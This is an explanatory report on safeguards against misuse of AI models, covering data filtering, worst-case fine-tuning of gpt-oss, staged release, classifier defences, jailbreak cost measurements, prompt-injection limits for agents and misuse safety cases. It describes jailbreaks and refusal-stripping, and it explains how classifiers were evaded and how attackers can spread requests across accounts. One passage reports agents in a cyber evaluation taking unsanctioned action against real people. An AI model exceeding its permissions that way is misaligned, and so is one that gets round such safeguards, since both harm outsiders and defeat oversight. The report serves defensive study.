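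Filtering barely changed the models' general ability. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests unrelated to biology. However, *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, reports that the strong filter caused a small drop on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while the weak filter caused no notable loss. On some other tests, the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one.

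The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the papers came from the same body of work as the test questions. Every model improved, but the models trained on filtered data still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. The circuit-breaking model matched the unfiltered model after a small amount of tampering. It also lost its protection after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which did not affect the filtered models' scores.

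By this measure, filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best earlier defences. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is still a low barrier in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the model was trained on, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more. Casper and colleagues estimate that tampering on this scale may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

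The need for training data is a more promising obstacle to attackers. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to build, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. An attacker without expert help might be unable to produce the training data the model needs. EleutherAI therefore claims that filtering makes a model resistant to tampering, but not that it would withstand any amount of good data. A state laboratory with its own experts would have much less trouble producing that data.

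The experiment tested small, text-only models that had not been trained to act as assistants, and it measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues cite a separate study that reached similar conclusions with even smaller models. But models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to make toxic. The researchers suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not against general tendencies that require no special facts.

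### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

A model that has never learned a subject can still use information about it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

This matters because many products now let a model search the web and read what it finds. The test made the task easier for the model by including the right passage, and nothing misleading, in every prompt. In practice, someone has to find that passage first. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large ones.

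Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. But none of the defences held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Combining filtering with circuit breaking is therefore more useful on a hosted model, whose users cannot freely alter the weights. EleutherAI also sees an advantage in filtered models' ability to use supplied information, because a host could train a model without the sensitive knowledge and then connect it to a specialist database for trusted users only.

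### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Developers had usually tested the version they were about to publish and reported how often it refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are little evidence of how safe an open-weight model is, because an attacker can modify it.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained the model to stop refusing. They then used OpenAI's best in-house methods to train it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

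The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. Further training also raised its scores on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that they ran without its refusals. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models were about equal on average. The comparison mattered because OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its internal threshold for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

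They also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but by a small margin. In the SecureBio tests it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model when both could search the web. The unaltered gpt-oss had less of an advantage, and on most biology tests at least one existing open-weight model performed about as well.

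OpenAI's model card set out two questions on which the release decision depended. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High threshold. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the company's strongest fine-tuning had not done so. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and the comparison suggested that it would not. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

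OpenAI did not rely on the model's safeguards to justify releasing gpt-oss, because the test had removed the refusals and the data filtering had no clear effect. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The company considered the release acceptable because the model was not capable enough to cross the threshold even when its safeguards failed.

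The filtering result seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, possibly because the two filters differed greatly. One halved the amount of biology text, which left plenty to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on one subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering may be sensitive to such details. They add that a precise comparison is impossible because developers often don't report in their model cards how much data they removed.

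Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added, because they did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training. But they used fairly small specialist datasets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might get more from the model than they did. All five authors worked for OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

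Comparing each release with existing models can let the total risk keep growing, because each new model can pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say that developers must consider absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if progress continued.

### What later releases have done

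For some time, few developers followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, including gpt-oss. Six developers mentioned filtering or selecting data for safety, often in only a few sentences. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI published a test of what hostile fine-tuning could achieve. Developers may have done more than they reported.

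Thinking Machines, an American start-up, ran a comparable test before publishing its Inkling model in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's internal tests, outside testing by four organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. According to NVIDIA, which lists the model on its developer site, the tests included versions with their refusals suppressed. Like OpenAI, the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, which a comparison of test scores can miss.

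On 3 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy that sets conditions for releasing a model's weights based on how the model compares with existing ones. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will place each model in one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model that is below the best existing open-weight model once it passes the relevant safety tests. A model that matches or exceeds the best open-weight model needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the level of the best models of any kind, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence that the remaining risk is well below its red lines.

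DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service. This is more realistic than testing the hosted product, though not necessarily as severe as hostile fine-tuning. DeepSeek also makes the release decision itself. In the upper two tiers, an ethics committee of at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams decides, with outside experts invited when necessary, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Each stronger open-weight release, by DeepSeek or anyone else, raises the threshold below which the next model falls into the lowest tier and gets the lightest review.

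### Staged and withheld release

A developer that doubts its safeguards can keep the weights private or delay their release. As early as 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

Tse and colleagues propose three zones for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone strips the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage access, for example by offering a hosted service or giving the weights only to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 followed the yellow-zone approach.

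A staged release gives the developer time to discover unexpected uses and fix the model while still controlling every copy. It also gives defenders early access, which they can use, for instance, to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with the same model.

Hosted models can also have staged releases. In June 2026 OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the request of the Trump administration. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that the government would approve access customer by customer. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could still withdraw a partner's access. A developer that hands over the weights, even to approved users, has to trust each recipient not to pass them on.

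Several techniques could give users more access than a hosted service but less than a full download. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and let users run the rest, or lock the model to particular hardware. It could also encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs that the developer has processed. Casper and colleagues consider all three techniques immature. Splitting the model slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Current methods for running encrypted models can handle only tens of millions of weights, far fewer than the 117 billion in gpt-oss-120b.

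### Protecting weights from theft

Withholding the weights works only if nobody steals them. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights bypasses every classifier and account check around it. The stolen model still has its trained refusals, but the thief can remove them as easily as they could from a published model.

RAND's five-level scale of attackers also gives developers a set of security targets. The second level covers a single skilled attacker, the third covers criminal groups and insiders, the fourth covers the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and the fifth covers the highest-priority state operations. Each target applies to the whole organisation, including its staff, buildings and suppliers, because a weakness in any of them could let a thief in.

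The right level of security depends on who might want the model and what they would do with it. Security that stops criminals but not intelligence services may still keep a model away from terrorists, as long as a state that steals the model doesn't leak it. Such security offers little protection if the state itself is the danger.

Theft of a model's weights matters less once people can freely download an equally capable model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so security gives a developer exclusive control for only a limited time. If the developer plans to publish the weights, protecting them from theft matters mostly before release. A leak while vetted partners are still testing the model would end the staged release.

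### Why publication cannot be reversed

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can make their own copies. The developer can take down the original download page but cannot delete or change those copies. They work without any connection to the developer, and their owners can share them. Casper and colleagues note that gpt-oss-120b had more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

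In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it, and someone who wants the dangerous version has no reason to do so.

Because publication is permanent, a safety test of a published model also has to show that its safeguards can withstand methods of attack that nobody has invented yet. An attacker can keep the file and try again later with better tools, whereas the host of a model can respond to a new attack by updating the model or its filters. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. If a developer discovers only after publication that a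 model belongs in their red zone, the only remaining safeguards are outside the model, such as action by the platforms that host copies.

A hidden pattern in the weights may help investigators trace a copy, but it does not bring the copy back. Common modifications such as fine-tuning and compression can also make many of these patterns undetectable.

### What the safeguards cost

Filtering adds little to a developer's computing bill. O'Brien and colleagues put the figure at 0.83%, which might fall for a larger model because the work of filtering grows with the amount of text, while the work of training also grows with the size of the model. Mistakes are more expensive because, as Casper and colleagues warn, a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to retrain the model.

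Tamper-resistant training takes more computation and does more harm to model quality. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to test TAR, a leading method, because it takes a lot of computation and is delicate to use, and earlier studies had found that it damaged unrelated abilities and offered only limited resistance to fine-tuning.

A realistic worst-case test also requires substantial resources. OpenAI used the same training system it uses for its leading models, specialist biology data, and outside evaluators. A small developer might be unable to imitate a well-funded attacker, even though it could publish a model that such an attacker would want.

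Developers have little commercial reason to pay for safeguards built into model weights, since most of the benefit goes to others. Casper and colleagues describe research on durable safeguards as a risky investment with limited reward.

### What remains untested

One of the 16 open problems that Casper and colleagues list is whether filtering can separate closely intertwined abilities. Dangerous virology is fairly distinct within the scientific literature, but attacking a computer system takes largely the same knowledge as defending it. Nobody knows whether a developer could remove the ability to attack and keep the ability to defend.

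It is also unknown how well filtering works for larger models. They learn more from each document, so a filter that works for a model with 6.9 billion weights may let through enough dangerous material for a model many times that size to learn from. A large model might also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Filtering is also harder when the data includes many languages, or images as well as text.

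Research on tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning. People can also alter a model by compressing it, merging it with another model or removing some of its weights, and researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant defences against determined attacks of these kinds. Laboratories have no standard set of tests, so their results are hard to compare. A developer could even choose a superficial safeguard that happens to do well on the test the developer reports.

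All of these experiments measure benchmark performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies a key gap in the evidence on how well open-weight safeguards work in the real world. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether developers can make models tamper-resistant enough to meaningfully hinder attackers, and whether a shortage of suitable training data would stop a real attacker once the computing is cheap.

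## Safeguards at the point of use

A developer that hosts its own model can add to the safeguards in the weights by checking who is asking, filtering requests and answers, limiting what the model can do with other software, and withdrawing access. These controls run on the developer's machines, so a customer who can only send requests cannot retrain or delete them.

### A request's path through a hosted service

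Suppose a customer wants a hosted assistant to write a letter in which a bank asks someone to confirm their account details. Before the customer can send any request, the host checks their account with the service. It may know the customer's name, payment card, approximate location and any past suspensions, but it does not yet know what they will ask.

Hosts often know less about their customers than a government would like. In June 2026 the US government barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not tell US citizens from other users, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

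Next, an input classifier reads the request and can stop it before it reaches the model. The classifier can't take the model's answer into account, and it may block a legitimate request, since the person asking for the letter may work for the bank. If the request passes, the model reads it with the rest of the conversation. The model may refuse, as its developer trained it to, or help with only part of the task.

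An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway through. It can therefore catch harmful text even when the request looked innocent, but it cannot determine how the customer will use the answer.

All these filters work on one conversation at a time. A later review of the account can compare many conversations and link accounts that share a payment card. One request to draft a letter from a bank is unremarkable, but 400 in a weekend, each for a letter to a different person, strongly suggest fraud. Someone could also split a dangerous project into questions that each look like coursework and ask them over several weeks, and only a comparison across requests would expose it.

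The review usually comes after the customer has received the answers, so it mainly limits further harm. It also requires the host to keep records of conversations, which some customers would prefer it didn't.

If the review finds misuse, the host can suspend the account. The offender then has to pass the account check again under another identity. When a new account needs only an email address, suspension may delay the offender by only a few minutes.

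### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its input and output classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains them. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, explaining school chemistry is permitted, but helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model then writes thousands of requests and answers of both kinds, and the classifiers learn from these examples. To cover a new danger, staff change the list and retrain the classifiers.

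The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer most questions in a subject despite its safeguards. A jailbreak that works on only one question is of limited use to a novice trying to make a weapon, who would need many detailed answers and could not tell which were wrong.

In a simplified version of the paper's reasoning, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step project. The chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, and a universal jailbreak is dangerous because it breaks that assumption.

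Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

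The researchers then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons. In an automated test with jailbreaks that were not in its training data, it blocked 95% of attempts, while the model's trained refusals alone blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

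These results come from two different systems. Human experts spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused too much, while the later, practical version faced only automated attacks. The paper therefore does not show that either system both resisted experts and had a low refusal rate.

### The 2026 version

Later testing found universal jailbreaks against the original design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. A vulnerability counted as serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and testers took an average of 27 hours to find them.

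One weakness was that the output classifier read the model's answer without the request, so it could miss answers that looked harmless alone but harmful when read with the request. The new design therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads both. This improved security but used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

To reduce the computing required, Anthropic added a first check called a linear probe, which estimates whether a conversation is harmful from the internal signals the model produces as it writes. The probe itself needs almost no extra computing. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system combined both scores to decide whether to block the answer.

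Testers made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the finished system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. In a trial on real traffic during the month to 1 January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

The new classifiers used 3.5% as much computation as the previous ones. If the previous classifiers still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the new ones would add less than 1%.

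The drop in cost is better established than the gain in security. At the old system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four serious vulnerabilities. Even with no improvement, chance alone would produce one or none about one time in nine. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. All the authors work for Anthropic.

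A successful jailbreak can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on a test of difficult science questions, on which the model normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap suggests that attackers may find other jailbreaks that reduce the model's performance less.

### How long experts need

Government testers have tracked how much work it takes to defeat leading companies' safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than 7 hours in the second. They exploited a publicly known weakness in the first but had to develop a new attack for the second.

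The institute had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It expects a novice would take far longer than an expert to develop one, but the novice might not need to if an expert shares one that still works.

Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the comparison covers one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find for other kinds of request, and that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent models. Models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences.

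Newer figures from other testers also vary widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026 its testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. They jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, and Grok in its weakest subject for $24.

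Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. One success would give the attacker much less than a universal jailbreak would. Account monitoring matters because a host that suspends the attacker after ten suspicious requests prevents the other 40 attempts on Astra.

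Automation may make expert hours a less useful measure. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool may take a long time to build, but reusing it may take much less human effort.

### False alarms and human review

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which ten are harmful. Its classifier catches all ten but also flags 0.1% of the harmless requests. Then:

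false alarms = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 a day

share of flagged requests that are harmful = 10 ÷ (10 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

The classifier is right about 99.9% of harmless requests, yet about 999 of every 1,000 requests it flags are harmless.

If a person spends five minutes on each flagged request, a day's flagged requests take about 830 hours to review, which requires just over 100 reviewers working eight-hour days. Each reviewer would see a harmful request about once every ten days, after nearly a thousand harmless ones, and may start to assume that every alarm is false. Halving the false-alarm rate would halve the number of reviewers needed but still leave 500 false alarms for each harmful request. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million.

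A host can avoid most of this work by letting the classifier block requests automatically, but it would then mistakenly refuse 10,000 customers a day. Many of them are likely to be specialists, because their ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A host can exempt vetted users, such as biologists, from some filters. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the strict biology and cyber filters, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*.

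Grouping alarms by account can reduce the reviewers' work much further. Suppose the ten million requests come from a million customers who send ten each. If false alarms were random, about 45 customers a day would have two or more, and only one customer every eight days would have three or more. An account that sent all ten harmful requests would stand out.

False alarms often come from the same legitimate users. A toxicologist may set off several every day, but reviewers can learn to recognise such a user from the account's history. An offender who spreads ten requests over ten accounts is harder to find, unless the account check leaves some link between them.

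### Limits that do not depend on a model's judgement

Classifiers and trained refusals depend on a model to identify what is harmful. A host or downstream deployer can also set fixed limits, which ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output. These limits matter most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software, such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment system.

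*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats fixed limits as a defence separate from the model's own robustness. It notes that the same text can be harmless in a closed chatbot but dangerous in an agent with permission to change a database.

Consider an agent that books business travel. Its deployer could set three kinds of limit:

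- Tool permissions: the agent can read the traveller's calendar and use one booking site, but it cannot open their email or transfer money.
- A spending limit: the payment system rejects anything above $800 a trip.
- Approval for irreversible acts: the traveller must confirm before the agent buys a ticket that the airline will not refund.

Someone could hide instructions for the travel agent in a web page it opens. This attack is called prompt injection, and models often follow the hidden instructions. In developers' own tests of models released up to July 2025, attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to Bengio and colleagues. The travel agent might follow the instructions, but it still could not read the traveller's email or spend more than $800.

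A fixed limit allows any use that stays within it, good or bad. The booking site would accept a fraudulent $700 hotel reservation as readily as a real one. Permissions that look safe separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read private files and send messages can leak the files.

Someone who has to approve fifty actions a day may stop reading them, so the deployer should reserve human approval for actions that are hard to undo. The approver also needs to see the actual payment or message, because a manipulated agent may describe it misleadingly.

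The AI Security Institute learned in July 2026 how much an agent's permissions matter. It was testing agents on a cybersecurity task with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Staff noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

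The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had tightened the agents' internet access, begun monitoring runs as they happened and resumed most of its testing, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The open connection had given the agents a way to reach outsiders, and without it the same decisions would have had much less effect.

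Fixed limits do little when the answer itself is harmful. A model can explain a laboratory procedure without access to a payment system or mailbox, so the host still has to rely on filters, refusals and account checks.

### What application safeguards cost

The computing cost of classifiers has fallen, in Anthropic's case from almost a quarter of the cost of running the model to perhaps 1%. Labor is now probably the larger expense, because reviewers have to investigate suspicious accounts and answer customers who think the host has wrongly blocked them. Expert testing also costs money, although Anthropic paid only $95,000 to the people who attacked its prototype.

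The testing has to cover the whole service. During the prototype's trial, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software fault. The service kept sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged it, which a better classifier would not have fixed.

Spending limits and tool permissions are much cheaper, since most payment systems and business software already support them. A small deployer can set them without employing AI researchers. The main drawback is inconvenience, because an agent that pauses for approval saves its user less time.

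### Repair and removal

A host can repair these safeguards after release without retraining the model. It can retrain a classifier, change a threshold or withdraw a permission, and the change applies to every customer. Simple repairs may take only days. Attackers therefore cannot count on a jailbreak to keep working, and using it repeatedly may help the host discover it.

Some flaws take longer to fix. The US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 because of a jailbreak that exposed its cybersecurity abilities. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had addressed the jailbreak, and the model was available again the next day. Those 18 days included time for the government's decisions as well as the technical work, so the repair itself may have been quicker.

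During the suspension, the commentator thezvi argued in *AI #173* that a real fix was impossible because attack and defence overlap so much. A classifier would either let some attackers through or block a great deal of legitimate programming. This objection is strong for cybersecurity, because a host can quickly close one known route, but the next attacker may find another request that looks like honest work. Forbidden questions about biological weapons have fewer everyday uses, so they are easier to filter.

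Hosts also have to decide which flaws to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the scale also covers how widely a jailbreak works and how easy it is to use.

None of these controls is in the downloaded file, so none applies when someone runs the weights alone. Safeguards on hosted models can still give governments and companies time to prepare for an ability before it becomes cheap and widely available, if those models are more capable than anything people can download. The AI Security Institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Its December 2025 report put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

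### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of its most advanced new models. The pause will last until Anthropic has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development.

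Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but for different reasons. The company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that a model's risk of misuse depends on "what safeguards its developers put in place, and how they test them". The pause applies that view to Anthropic's own products. Anthropic's classifiers had done well in its published tests, and Fable 5 was among the two hardest models to jailbreak in FAR.AI's comparison. But a failure rate that is acceptable for one model may be too high for a more capable one, because each successful jailbreak gives the attacker more help.

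## Measuring and combining safeguards of different kinds

Researchers use a different unit to measure safeguards at each layer. They count diverted chips for export controls, fine-tuning steps for safeguards in the weights, and hours of expert testing for hosted services. None of these numbers converts directly into harm prevented.

A count of diverted chips does not show what the buyers do with them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Stopping half of that trade would prevent far more harm if the chips were training weapons software than if they were running shopping assistants.

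The number of fine-tuning steps needed to remove a model's safeguards doesn't account for the attacker's circumstances. Ten thousand steps are easy for someone with suitable training data but may be useless to someone without it, and nobody needs to run any steps once someone else has published an altered copy of the model.

The hours experts need to break a safeguard do not show how long a novice would need, especially one who can copy an expert's jailbreak. They also apply only to the route the experts tested. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried publicly known jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and found it moderately robust. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that people who run the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards however well it does on such tests. The results are therefore only a lower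 bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

To convert any of these units into an estimate of harm, an analyst also has to know how many people will try to cause the harm, how far they would get without the model, when they would give up, what they would do if blocked, and how much damage a success would cause.

### From testers' effort to yearly risk

One published method tries to supply those missing quantities for hosted models. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Here the developer has to show that the assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm a year. The method has six steps:

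1. Experts on the danger write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Paid testers try to get useful answers from the protected assistant. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give. Each tester's results form a curve that relates time spent evading safeguards to requests fulfilled.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Testers keep their accounts during the main test but learn when they would have lost one, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity check again.
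4. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate the evasion time for any number of requests.
5. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success causes, and how likely an attempt is to succeed after a given time, both without the assistant and with an unprotected version.
6. The developer uses the evasion times to work out how much the safeguards delay attackers, and then calculates the yearly risk.

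The calculation in the last step is:

yearly risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *f(t)* describes how long attackers persist, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates the risk when attackers can use the protected assistant and when they have no assistant from the company, and the difference is the uplift.

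In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by using up attackers' time. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests a week to an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E(r)* weeks. Then:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker can reach the same chance of success as before, but it takes longer, and some attackers will give up first.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 50 people a year attempt a harmful project. Half give up after 10 weeks and half after 30. Without the assistant, nobody in the first group succeeds, and 0.5% of the second group do. With an unprotected assistant, 1% of the first group and 4% of the second succeed.

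Suppose that getting answers to ten weeks' worth of requests takes another 20 weeks of evading safeguards. In 30 weeks, the persistent attackers make only as much progress as they would have made in 10 with the unprotected assistant, so 1% of them succeed. Assume the other attackers quit without succeeding. The expected number of successes a year is 0.125 without the assistant, 1.25 with the unprotected assistant and 0.25 with the protected one. The safeguards cut the assistant's uplift from 1.125 successes a year to 0.125, or one every eight years.

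The same 20 weeks would prevent much less harm if attackers were willing to persist for years. Estimating harm from expert hours therefore also requires an estimate of how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

Clymer and colleagues have the developer continue testing after release, because attackers keep learning, and correct the deployment within a month if the estimated risk is about to cross the threshold. They simulated the sudden discovery of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, yearly risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A month's delay was therefore acceptable in the simulation, but it would be much too long for a harm that someone could cause in a few days.

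### How well the assumptions hold

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Some assumptions are easier to make conservative than others.

Testing with skilled, well-paid people is conservative because most novices would be slower. Testers can also take the requests in any order, while a real attacker might need the answers in a particular sequence.

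The assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed is weaker, because a famous jailbreak or a more capable AI model could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The mathematical model also assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers can copy one another. If one publishes a jailbreak, *E(r)* drops for all of them at once, and in the invented example the uplift could rise ninefold.

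Attackers can also spend money as well as time. The paper's novice has up to $30,000. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for the best-defended models for less than about $14,000, so the novice might be able to buy one from somebody else. Clymer and colleagues partly cover this by giving testers a comparable budget and having the developer buy jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice.

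The most doubtful assumption is that attackers will make the same requests to the protected assistant as they would to an unprotected one. Someone refused by one assistant can ask another. The risk model can include this alternative, but only in the baseline. Suppose, in the invented example, that a downloadable model raises the persistent attackers' success rate from 0.5% to 1%. The baseline rises to 0.25 successes a year. The total with the hosted assistant in use is still 0.25, so the assistant now adds nothing. The developer's safety case looks better even though the total has not fallen.

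The argument also requires the safeguards to stay in place. Clymer and colleagues argue that they will, because nobody outside the company seems likely to be both willing and able to remove them. That may be reasonable for a well-secured hosted model, but it is false for a model with published weights, and it stops being true if someone steals the hosted model's weights.

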